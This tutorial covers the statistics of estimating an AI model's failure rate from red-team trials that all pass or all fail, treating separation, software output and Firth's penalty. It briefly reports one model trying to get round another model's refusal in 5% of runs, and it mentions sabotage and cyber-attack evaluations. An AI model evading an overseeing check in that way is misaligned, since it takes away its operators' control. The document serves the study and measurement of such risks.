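# Estimating a model's failure rate when every trial passes or every trial fails: complete separation, Firth's penalty and reference priors

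## Pass/fail trials, failure rates and likelihood

Red teaming tests an AI model by trying to make it do things its developer forbids, such as leaking a password or helping to build a weapon. Testers often score each attempt as a pass or a failure and then estimate how often the model fails. The standard method, maximum likelihood, is unreliable when every attempt has the same result. If the model passes all 20 attempts, the estimated failure rate is exactly zero with a standard error of zero, which is more certainty than 20 attempts can justify. If it fails all 20, the estimate is exactly 100%, again with a standard error of zero. Statisticians know this problem from regression models, where they call it separation, and they disagree to some extent about how to handle it.

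### Why tests come out all one way

Trials take time and money, which limits how many can be run. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of how organisers brief their testers, found that human testers were given between 30 minutes and two weeks, while automated attackers typically had a maximum number of queries. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, ran three of its 16 models only once because compute was limited.

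The problem is worse for long tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through over many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from ten attempts per model and range. A completed attack counts as a failure here, even though the testers asked for it, because it is the outcome they are worried about. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would complete none of its ten attempts about 60% of the time.

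Large test sets also become small when divided by topic or difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave OpenAI's models 226 hacking challenges, but only seven were in the hardest class, "Elite", and neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual error bars are based.)

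For some models, the event really is rare. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model refuses the tested model permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage in tests covering four Claude models and 297 scenarios. A model may also be too weak to do the harm. No model had completed the cyber range "Cooling Tower" until a version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

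The opposite case, in which every trial fails, is now common in tests of dangerous capability, where completing a task counts as a failure. For example, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite on every attempt. The algebra is the same as for an all-pass sample, with passes and failures swapped.

### What counts as a trial

A trial is one run of the test procedure that ends in one verdict, and the number of trials is n. With a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can be a trial. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts the whole exchange as one trial, because the messages depend on each other. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. The red team in the example therefore has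 20 trials only if it started afresh 20 times.

The choice of what counts as a trial changes the failure rate as well as the count. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, another testing firm, attacked GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in outside content and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario. With the same model and attacks, the failure rate would be lower if each attempt were a trial, rather than each set of 15.

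The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, ends in a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) sets out what the statement has to contain:

- a criterion for which responses count as undesirable;
- a distribution of harmful goals from which the testers draw their requests;
- the conditions of the attack, including its method and resources.

Changing any of these may change p even if the model stays the same. Kaur likewise argues against treating a harm rate as a property of the model. "The model's failure rate" is therefore shorthand for the model's failure rate under a particular test.

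Published results tend to conflate uncertainty about the failure rate in the tested setting with uncertainty about failure rates in other settings. OpenAI correctly warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model will respect every restriction in other settings, which have their own failure rates. But the 20 passes leave the rate uncertain even in the setting where the red team collected them, and likelihood methods address this narrower uncertainty. For now, we assume that the 20 trials are independent and share a single failure rate p, and that the scoring is correct.

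### The binomial likelihood

Under those assumptions the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. Before the test, p is fixed and k is uncertain. Afterwards k is known, and the same formula, now read as a function of p, is the binomial likelihood. For 0 failures in 20 trials it reduces to

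L(p) = (1 − p)²⁰.

The table gives its value at several failure rates, along with the same rates on the logit and probit scales, which come up below.

| Failure rate p | Probability of 0 failures in 20 | Logit of p | Probit of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.012 | −1.39 | −0.84 |
| 5% | 0.36 | −2.94 | −1.64 |
| 1% | 0.82 | −4.60 | −2.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | −6.91 | −3.09 |

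The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the observed result most probable. To find it, take the logarithm of the likelihood, which apart from a constant is k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), and look at its slope:

k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p).

When the sample contains both outcomes, the slope is zero at p = k/n, so the estimate is the observed share of failures. When k = 0, the first term is zero and the slope is −n/(1 − p). This is negative everywhere, so the likelihood rises as p falls and reaches its maximum at p = 0. When k = n, the likelihood rises with p and reaches its maximum at p = 1.

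A failure rate of zero does make 20 passes more probable than any other rate does, but not by much. A 1% rate makes the result 82% as probable, and a model that fails one time in 20 still passes all 20 trials in more than a third of such tests. Even many more trials may not reveal a rare failure. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, Kaur calculates, a model would pass all 520 prompts of the public benchmark AdvBench 59% of the time.

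The estimated standard error should measure this uncertainty, but it is zero when k = 0. Its formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), with k/n substituted for the unknown p. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then collapses to a point. Bowyer and colleagues show this collapse on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. One failure in 20 would give an estimate of 5% and an interval from about −4.6% to 14.6%, so changing a single verdict would widen the interval from a point to a range that includes impossible rates. With 20 trials, the interval goes below zero for anything from one to three failures.

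### Logit and probit models

Testers usually want to know how the failure rate varies, for example whether a new version of a model fails less often than the old one, or how quickly failures increase as an attacker tries harder. They can answer such questions with a regression model for pass/fail outcomes, which uses a function to convert a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. The function is needed because the sum can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

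The logit model, better known as logistic regression, uses the logarithm of the odds. With no predictors it has a single coefficient, the intercept β₀:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀, or equivalently p = 1/(1 + e^(−β₀)).

The probit model sets the failure rate to p = Φ(β₀), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is equivalent to drawing a hidden score for each trial from a normal distribution with mean β₀ and standard deviation 1, and counting the trial as a failure if the score exceeds zero. Bowyer and colleagues generate pass/fail results this way when they simulate two models answering the same questions. If the noise in the hidden score is logistic instead of normal, the result is the logit model.

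An intercept-only logistic or probit model is the binomial model with the failure rate on a transformed scale. The maximum likelihood estimate of its intercept, β₀, is the logit (or probit) of k/n. A failure rate of 5 per cent is −2.94 on the logit scale, and each further tenfold drop in a small failure rate subtracts about 2.3. Zero has no finite logit, so after 20 passes and no failures the estimate of β₀ diverges to minus infinity.

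Now add one predictor, x:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x.

If x is 0 for the old version of a model and 1 for the new one, β₀ is the log odds of failure for the old version and β₁ is the change in log odds. The odds ratio, which is the new version's odds of failure divided by the old version's, is e^β₁. One group with no failures is enough to make an estimate infinite. In OpenAI's test with the refused action, GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% failure rate gives a finite estimate of β₀, but Astra's rate of zero makes the estimate of β₁ minus infinity.

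The predictor can also be a quantity, such as the number of messages an attacker may send, in which case β₁ is the increase in the log odds of failure per extra message. A similar problem arises with AISI's "time horizon", the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Here the predictor is task length. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task for this measurement, and reports that without the limit success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the tests contain no task length at which its success rate drops to 80%.

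### Information, priors and intervals

Fisher information measures how precisely the likelihood is expected to determine a parameter. It is the expected square of the log-likelihood's slope at the true parameter value. For n trials, it equals n/(p(1 − p)) when the parameter is p, and the standard error given earlier is one over its square root. When the parameter is the logit of p, the information is np(1 − p).

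As p approaches zero, the standard error shrinks on the probability scale and grows on the logit scale. With 20 trials and a true failure rate of 0.1%, it is 0.7 percentage points on the probability scale, which looks precise, and about 7 units on the logit scale, which is too large to be useful. Both figures are correct, because 20 trials will almost certainly all pass whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a million, and those rates are nearly equal as probabilities but far apart as logits (−6.9 and −13.8). Whether the difference matters depends on how many times people will use the model and how bad one failure would be.

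Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over p that describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the trials. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to total one gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the trials. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior throughout. With that prior, the posterior density after 0 failures in 20 trials is 21(1 − p)²⁰, which is the likelihood rescaled to have an area of one. A prior that favoured low failure rates would shift the posterior closer to zero.

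Confidence intervals and credible intervals look alike but mean different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true failure rate in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, and the interval from any one sample either contains the true rate or doesn't. A 95% credible interval contains the rate with 95% posterior probability, given the prior and the data. Calculating how likely it is that the model's failure rate is below 5% therefore requires a posterior.

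Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, and it can be used to judge either kind of interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, with coverage of only 92.5% even at 100 trials. All-pass samples can make coverage much lower at a particular rate. If the true failure rate is 5% and each test has 20 trials, 36% of tests produce no failures, and each of those gives an interval containing only zero. Coverage is then about 64%.

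### Three questions about the same trials

Someone who asks for the failure rate may want a point estimate, a single number to use in a forecast. Multiplying that estimate by a million expected uses gives the expected number of failures, which is zero if the red team's estimate of zero is used.

An upper bound, which the true failure rate probably does not exceed, is more useful than a point estimate to a developer deciding whether to release the model. Upper bounds here are one-sided 95% limits unless stated otherwise. An upper bound can be informative even when the point estimate is useless, because 20 passes with no failures are evidence against high failure rates, although they cannot distinguish between very low ones.

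Comparing failure rates between groups generally takes far more data than bounding a single rate. Kaur gives an example with a failure rate of 1%. A model with that rate would pass all of 299 prompts less than 5% of the time, so a clean run is decent evidence that the rate is lower. An 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the rate requires about 3,679 prompts for each version.

When two models are compared on a small group of trials, the estimated odds ratio can be infinite or undefined. Of 14 targets in OpenAI's test of sandbox escapes, all programs that read file formats, GPT-6 Astra broke five and GPT-5.6 Sol broke none. The estimated odds ratio is infinite, though few people would doubt that Astra is the better attacker. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, so the odds ratio there is zero divided by zero, and the trials give no reason to rank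 one model above the other.

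## Complete separation: why maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate

Whether a logistic regression has a finite maximum likelihood estimate depends entirely on how the passes and failures are arranged among the predictor values. In *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, Albert and Anderson (1984) sorted samples into complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap, and proved that only overlap gives finite estimates.

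### Six trials, arranged three ways

Suppose a red team runs six trials and varies x, the number of messages the attacker may send. The table shows a possible result of each type.

| Arrangement | Passes at x = | Failures at x = |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Quasi-complete separation | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Overlap | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |

The general definitions of separation use a weighted sum of the predictors, with the intercept counting as a predictor that always equals 1. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2020) restates these definitions.

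- Complete separation: some choice of weights makes the sum positive for every failure and negative for every pass.
- Quasi-complete separation: no weights do that, but some make the sum zero or more for every failure and zero or less for every pass, and not zero for all of them.
- Overlap: no weights do either.

In the completely separated sample, the sum x − 3.5 separates all the failures from all the passes. In the quasi-complete sample, the best choice is x − 3, which is zero for both trials at three messages, one of which passed and one of which failed. In the overlapping sample, the model failed at three messages and passed at four, so no cut-off puts all the failures on one side and all the passes on the other.

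A comparison between two versions of a model is quasi-completely separated when one version never fails and the other has both outcomes. This happened in OpenAI's test with the refused action, where GPT-6 Astra's runs all fall on one side of the dividing line and GPT-5.6 Sol's runs all lie on it.

### Why the likelihood keeps rising

Write xᵢ for the list of predictor values in trial i and β for the list of coefficients. Let sᵢ equal xᵢ if the trial failed and −xᵢ if it passed. In a logistic regression, the probability of the result that actually occurred in trial i is then

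1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ·β)),

and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all trials. Now take weights d that separate the sample. By definition, sᵢ·d is zero or more for every trial and above zero for at least one. Start from any finite β and move to β + td, where t is a positive number. The exponent for trial i changes from −sᵢ·β to −sᵢ·β − t(sᵢ·d), so no trial's probability falls and at least one rises. The new coefficients therefore have a higher likelihood than the old ones. Since this is true of every finite starting point, no finite β can be the maximum.

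The next table shows this for the six-trial samples. The intercept is set so that the predicted failure rate is 50% at 3.5 messages (3 messages for the quasi-complete sample), and only the slope changes.

| Slope | Complete separation | Quasi-complete separation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.247 | 0.006 |
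| 10 | 0.987 | 0.24998 | 0.00004 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under complete separation, the likelihood approaches but never reaches 1, the upper bound for any likelihood of this kind. Under quasi-complete separation, it approaches a lower limit, 0.25 here, because the model cannot give both a pass and a failure at the same x a probability above 50%.

With overlap, the likelihood peaks at a slope of about 1.21 and then falls, because increasing the coefficients in any direction makes at least one observed result less and less probable. As that result's probability approaches zero, so does the likelihood, so the maximum must be at finite coefficients. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove both halves of the argument in general form.

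The argument depends little on the logistic curve. Silvapulle published a parallel result in 1981 for pass/fail models in general, including probit. It requires a model with an intercept and a strictly increasing distribution function G, for which log G and log(1 − G) are both concave (they never curve upwards). All the estimates are then finite if and only if the sample overlaps, so switching from logit to probit does not make them all finite when the sample is separated.

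### All-pass samples and step-shaped curves

The 20 passes in the running example are completely separated, even though there is no predictor. The intercept is the only term, so giving it a weight of −1 makes the sum sᵢ equal to −1, which is negative as required, for every pass. The definition's condition on failures also holds because there are none. As β₀ falls, the likelihood rises from one in a million at β₀ = 0 to 0.87 at −5 and 0.999 at −10.

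Here the estimate is infinite only on the logit scale. The fitted failure rate itself is zero, which is well defined but a poor estimate.

Adding predictors to the model does not produce a finite estimate when every trial passes. The intercept still separates the sample by itself, and the slopes are arbitrary. With a single predictor x, whether the slope is 3 or −3, a low enough intercept gives a failure rate near zero at every tested value of x.

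When a predictor separates the outcomes, the sample contains both passes and failures, and the fitted curve becomes a step. Vågerö and Sundberg (2004), in *Logistic regression in three-point designs*, describe this for drug trials in which each patient responds once the dose exceeds a personal threshold. The median of their curve is the dose at which half of patients respond. Under complete separation, the curve's estimated steepness is infinite, and its median could be anywhere between the highest dose without a response and the lowest dose with one. In the completely separated six-trial sample, the failure rate jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between three and four messages. In the quasi-complete sample, it jumps at exactly three.

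Vågerö and Sundberg treat samples with only one type of response as a separate case. They write that such a sample shows only one thing about the curve, that the doses were outside the range where the drug's effect changes, and that the experiment needs more doses in the direction of that range. For a red team with 20 passes, that would mean trying stronger attacks. The passes still put an upper limit on the failure rate under the attacks already tried, but they don't indicate how much stronger an attack would have to be to succeed.

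### What software prints

Fitting programs search for the maximum step by step and stop when the likelihood barely improves. On a separated sample they usually stop at a large but finite number, which a user may mistake for an estimate.

Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of each NBA team from the first 262 games of the 2014–15 season, using a logistic regression in which the log odds of one team beating another equal the difference between their strengths. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, while the San Antonio Spurs had won 13 of 17. Because the 76ers had no wins, the maximum likelihood estimate of their strength relative to the Spurs is minus infinity. R's standard fitting function instead put them 19.24 units below the Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning.

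The usual significance test is useless with these numbers. A Wald test divides the estimate by its standard error, and the result is significant if the ratio is beyond about ±2. The ratio here is −0.02, so the test gives no evidence that a team with no wins is weaker than the champions.

The ratio is small because the standard error grows much faster than the estimate. The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, and the log-likelihood becomes almost flat as the coefficient grows in magnitude. If a program fitting the 20 passes stopped at β₀ = −5, it would report a standard error of 2.7 and a ratio of −1.8. At −10 the standard error would be 33 and the ratio −0.3, and at −20 they would be about 4,900 and −0.004. The hypothesis under test is β₀ = 0, a failure rate of 50%. Twenty passes have a one-in-a-million chance under that hypothesis, yet the Wald test cannot reject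 it, and the evidence against it appears weaker the longer the program runs.

In *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) found the same pattern in a survey of trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it, which makes the sample quasi-completely separated. R reported a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98, again without a warning. The coefficient mostly reflects the 15 steps the program took, because each step of the standard algorithm adds about one unit on the logit scale once the curve is nearly flat. Rusch and colleagues worry that analysts who see the p-value will drop the fee from the model, even though it is the best predictor they have.

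Programs also give different results for the same data. UCLA's statistics help pages show output from now-old versions of four packages on two tiny made-up data sets. The table shows the results for the separating predictor, with standard errors in brackets.

| Package | Eight observations, complete separation | Ten observations, quasi-complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 4.49 (12.7), with a warning | 6.97 (21.5), with a warning |
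| SPSS | No estimates; reports a perfect fit | 17.9 (5,140); reaches its iteration limit |
| Stata | Stops and names the predictor | Drops the predictor and seven observations |
| R | 15.3 (27,363), with a vague warning | 19.2 (5,837), with a vague warning |

In the quasi-complete data set, all four packages give the same coefficient for the other predictor, −0.12, because its maximum likelihood estimate is finite. So some estimates can still be usable under quasi-complete separation. Stata's solution is risky for safety tests, though, because in a comparison between two versions of a model, it would drop the version that never failed and all its trials.

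For the completely separated data set, the result also depends heavily on the choice of test. SAS's Wald test of both predictors together gives a p-value of 0.94, while its likelihood ratio test, which compares how high the likelihood gets with and without the predictors, gives 0.004. The likelihood ratio result is more plausible, since the predictors divide the outcomes perfectly. But its p-value is still doubtful because, as Rusch and colleagues point out, the standard theory behind the test also fails under separation.

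A valid confidence interval for a separated coefficient has only one finite end. Lewis and Battey show in *On inference in high-dimensional logistic regression models with separated data* that exact methods produce such half-infinite intervals for some coefficients. For the 20 passes, the interval for β₀ runs from minus infinity to a finite upper limit. Converting it to probabilities gives a sensible interval for the failure rate, from zero to an upper bound.

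### Why the bootstrap cannot help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get error bars without a formula. It resamples the observed data many times with replacement, computes the estimate for each new sample, and uses the spread of those estimates to measure uncertainty.

The bootstrap resamples only observed outcomes, so it cannot measure uncertainty about a failure that has not yet occurred. If all 20 trials pass, every resample also consists of 20 passes. Every estimate is then zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero however many resamples the analyst draws. Simulating new trials from the fitted model fails in the same way, because a model with a failure rate of zero generates only passes.

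Bootstrapping a regression has the same problem. Weights that completely separate a sample also separate every resample drawn from it, so every refit has an infinite estimate. Even when a sample has one failure in 20 trials, about 36% of its bootstrap samples will contain no failures and give a logit of minus infinity.

In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples per interval and still found coverage well below the stated level in small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo notes that some published guidelines for evaluating AI systems still suggest bootstrap comparisons.

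### Detecting separation

A cross-tabulation reveals separation when there is one predictor, but with several, the separating weights may combine predictors in ways that no single table shows. Large coefficients are also an unreliable sign of separation. When Rusch and colleagues refitted the lake survey with a log link, which models the logarithm of the probability instead of the log odds, the fee's coefficient was only 0.72, with a standard error of 0.08. The model gave a fee-payer an 80% chance of visiting, although every fee-payer had visited. The only sign of a possible problem was the program's convergence warnings, which R does not store with the results.

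Some packages check for signs of separation during fitting. According to SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, the program starts checking after the eighth step. If the model by then predicts every observation correctly, SAS reports complete separation. The program detects quasi-complete separation by checking for very confident predictions together with very large variances, a test the manual describes as less foolproof. Another approach is to refit the model with more and more steps and see whether any standard error keeps growing. *Detect/check for separation and infinite maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression*, the guide to an R package, does this with data on endometrial cancer. By the 20th refit, one standard error had grown about 23 million-fold, while the others had less than doubled.

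Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, determines whether the sample is separated without fitting the model. The sum to maximise is the total of the values sᵢ·d, and the constraints require the weights d to make every sᵢ·d zero or more. If the sample overlaps, the only achievable total is zero. If separating weights exist, doubling them doubles the total, so the total has no upper limit. Konis (2007), in *Linear programming algorithms for detecting separated data in binary logistic regression models*, showed that such a check can be fast enough to run routinely with every fit.

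Reversing the same problem gives a proof of overlap. A sample overlaps exactly when every trial can be given a positive weight so that the weighted sum of the sᵢ is zero. With an intercept and one predictor, this means that failures and passes have the same total weight and the same weighted average of x. In the overlapping six-trial sample, weights of 1, 1 and 8 for the passes at 1, 2 and 4 messages, and 8, 1 and 1 for the failures at 3, 5 and 6, give both groups an average of 3.5. In the completely separated sample, the passes average at most 3 and the failures at least 4 whatever the weights, so the averages cannot be equal. An all-pass sample has no failures, so the total weights of passes and failures cannot be equal.

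Sablica and colleagues extend this test from pass/fail outcomes to ordered grades, unordered categories and rankings. Earlier statisticians had proved separate results for many of these models. The extension represents each observed outcome as a set of linear inequalities on hidden variables, such as "the hidden score lies between the second and third cut-offs". Each inequality gives one vector, describing how its boundary moves when the coefficients change. For a pass/fail trial, this vector is the sᵢ used above. Under mild conditions on the probabilities, a finite estimate exists if and only if the pooled vectors overlap, and one linear program can check this for all the models.

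Testers who grade responses on a finer scale than pass or fail can still meet the all-pass problem at the top of the scale. Suppose the grades are "refused", "partly complied" and "fully complied". In the standard ordered models, overlap requires at least one response in every grade. If no response fully complied, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for the cut-off between the top two grades, however many responses fall in the other grades.

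Rusch and colleagues implemented the theory in an R package, divoRce, which also identifies the observations and predictors that cause the separation. It can calculate with exact fractions. This matters because quasi-complete separation depends on some sums being exactly zero, and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot store numbers such as 0.1 exactly.

The rule can fail with the log link, where a probability can reach exactly 1 at a finite coefficient, so a separated sample may still have a finite estimate. In *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression*, Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) found that in another family of models, used for unordered categories, some heavy-tailed curves allow separated data to have a finite estimate and overlapping data to lack one. The exceptions in that family require at least three categories, so they do not affect pass/fail tests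 with logit or probit models.

### The sample or the world?

Separation is always a property of a sample under a particular model, and it may or may not reflect a real relationship. Sometimes a predictor does determine the outcome, in which case near-certain predictions are correct even though the coefficient has no finite estimate. UCLA's page also lists coding errors and predictors that duplicate the outcome as causes. If a red team scored each trial by whether the model leaked a password, and then used "password appears in transcript" as a predictor, it would get perfect separation and learn nothing from it. A broken scoring script that marks every trial as a pass would produce an all-pass sample.

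Complete separation often occurs simply because there are too few trials. In *Randomization-based inference for MCP-Mod*, Pin, Bretz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug study 10,000 times at several sizes. The smallest version had 49 patients, 7 on placebo and 14 on each of three doses. Complete separation occurred in 18.02% of simulated studies with 49 patients, 3.36% with 98 and none with 490. The simulations assumed that the drug had no effect, so every case of separation arose by chance.

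Vågerö and Sundberg's example shows why the frequency falls so quickly. They assume n patients at each of three doses, with true response rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The estimated slope is infinite if nobody responds at the lowest dose and everybody responds at the highest, which has probability 0.9ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ = 0.81ⁿ. That is 12% with 10 patients per dose, 1.5% with 20 and about 0.003% with 50.

More predictors make separation more likely, because they offer more combinations that might happen to divide the outcomes. Candès and Sur (2020), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, proved that for normally distributed predictors in large samples the change is abrupt, with a finite estimate almost always existing on one side of a boundary and almost never on the other. A red team that records dozens of features of each attack should therefore expect separation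 even in a fairly large test.

As long as the model keeps the same predictors, additional trials can end separation but cannot restore it once the sample overlaps. After one failure, a sample can no longer be all passes, however many later trials pass.

When failures are rare, it may take many trials to observe one. If a model fails on average once in a thousand trials, it takes about 3,000 trials to reduce the chance of an all-pass sample to 5%.

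## Firth's penalty and the Jeffreys prior

*Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (Firth, 1993) introduced a penalty to reduce bias, the gap between a parameter's true value and its average estimate over many repetitions of the same experiment. The penalty also gives finite estimates for separated samples, so it is now a standard remedy for separation. For 20 passes and no failures, it estimates a failure rate of 2.4%.

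### Removing bias in advance

In small samples, maximum likelihood tends to put logistic regression coefficients too far from zero, as Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, remind political scientists. The cause is the curvature of the logit scale. If the true failure rate is 20%, a sample with two failures too few lowers the estimated logit by more than a sample with two failures too many raises it, so the errors do not cancel. For an intercept-only model, the leading term of the bias is

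b(β₀) = (2p − 1) / (2np(1 − p)),

which is about −0.09 for 20 trials and a failure rate of 20%. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

One way to correct the bias is to estimate it and subtract it from the maximum likelihood estimate. Statisticians have estimated the bias with the formula above, the bootstrap and the jackknife, which refits the model with each observation left out in turn. All three methods fail when the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, because they start from it. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) calls these methods "corrective" and Firth's "preventive", because Firth's method changes the equation that produces the estimate.

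That equation sets the score, the slope of the log-likelihood, to zero. Near the solution, the score falls by roughly the Fisher information i(β) for each unit increase in β. Adding a small amount c to the score therefore moves the solution up by about c/i(β). To move it by −b(β), and so cancel the leading bias, Firth adds −i(β)b(β):

U(β) − i(β)b(β) = 0, where U(β) is the score.

With only an intercept, the score is k − np and the information is np(1 − p), so the equation becomes

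k − np + ½ − p = 0, which gives p = (k + ½)/(n + 1).

For 0 failures in 20 trials, Firth's estimate of the failure rate is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. For 20 failures in 20, it is 20.5/21, or 97.6%. The logits are −3.71 and 3.71.

*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2023) reports that the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² when the number of coefficients is fixed. The improvement can be large even in small samples. In *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias*, Kosmidis (2009) worked through every possible result of a 20-trial experiment, with four trials at each of five predictor values and a true slope of 1.5. Firth's estimate of the slope was off by −0.001 on average, and the maximum likelihood estimate by 0.144. The maximum likelihood average had to exclude infinite estimates, which had a 16% chance of occurring.

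Neither result guarantees low bias when failures are very rare. With 20 trials and a true failure rate of 20%, the average of Firth's estimates is −1.39 on the logit scale, which matches the true value to two decimal places. At 5%, the average is −2.79 and the true value is −2.94. At 0.1%, the average is −3.69 and the true value is −6.91, because nearly every set of 20 trials has no failures, and the estimate is then −3.71, the lowest that 20 trials can produce.

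### Why the penalised estimates are finite

With predictors in the model, the Fisher information is a matrix, X′WX. X has one row per trial and one column per coefficient, including a column of ones for the intercept. W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure rate that the model predicts for trial i. In logistic regression, solving Firth's equation is the same as maximising

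ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |X′WX|,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and |X′WX| is the determinant of the information, a single number that summarises how precisely the experiment should determine the coefficients together. With only an intercept, the determinant is np(1 − p). The slope of half its logarithm is ½ − p, exactly the term that Firth's equation adds to the score.

*Mean and median bias reduction* (Kosmidis, 2021) explains why the correction takes this form. The general correction has two parts. One depends on how the curvature of the log-likelihood varies with the outcomes, and it is zero in logistic regression because the curvature there depends only on the predictors and coefficients. The other is the slope of half the log determinant.

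Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, proposed Firth's method for separated data and conjectured that its estimates are always finite. Kosmidis and Firth later proved this, requiring only that X has full rank, meaning that no predictor is a weighted sum of the others.

The proof considers the determinant as one or more coefficients go to infinity. For some trials, the weighted sum of predictors also goes to plus or minus infinity. Their predicted failure rates approach 0 or 1, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) approaches zero and these trials stop contributing information. For any other trials, the sum stays finite because the diverging terms cancel. Those trials carry no information about the direction in which the coefficients are moving, so the determinant calculated from them alone is zero. The determinant for the whole sample therefore goes to zero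 and its logarithm to minus infinity.

The log-likelihood cannot offset this, because it never exceeds zero. Any given set of coefficients has a higher penalised log-likelihood than coefficients far enough from zero, so the maximum must occur at finite coefficients.

In the completely separated six-trial sample, where trials with one to three messages pass and those with four to six fail, the penalised slope is about 1.13 per message. The predicted failure rate rises from 36% at three messages to 64% at four, whereas maximum likelihood gives a jump from 0 to 100%. Kosmidis's 2021 review has a larger example, in which two predictors completely separate 100 observations. R's maximum likelihood routine gave the first predictor a coefficient of 62.6, with a standard error of 20,969 and a p-value of 0.998. Firth's method gave a coefficient of 5.3, with a standard error of 2.0 and a p-value of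 0.008.

### Half a failure and half a pass

The formula (k + ½)/(n + 1) is also the maximum likelihood estimate after adding half a failure and half a pass to the data. Haldane and Anscombe proposed this adjustment in the 1950s, long before Firth, but it does not extend easily to regression. According to the history in Kosmidis's 2009 paper, Hitchcock found in 1962 that the best constant to add for a logistic model with one predictor was a quarter when the predictor had three values, and zero when it had more. Later work found that no single constant was best.

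The estimate from a constant adjustment also depends on how the analyst lays out the data. If the 20 passes are in one row, adding half a failure and half a pass gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. If each trial has its own row and the analyst makes the same addition to every row, the total is 10 failures in 40 trials, or 25%.

Firth's method avoids this by using each trial's leverage, hᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the trial affects its own fitted value. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, write the equations as

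Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ + hᵢ(½ − pᵢ)) xᵢ = 0,

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This is equivalent to adding hᵢ/2 of a failure and hᵢ/2 of a pass at each trial's predictor values. The leverages change with the coefficients, so a program has to alternate between updating the additions and refitting the model.

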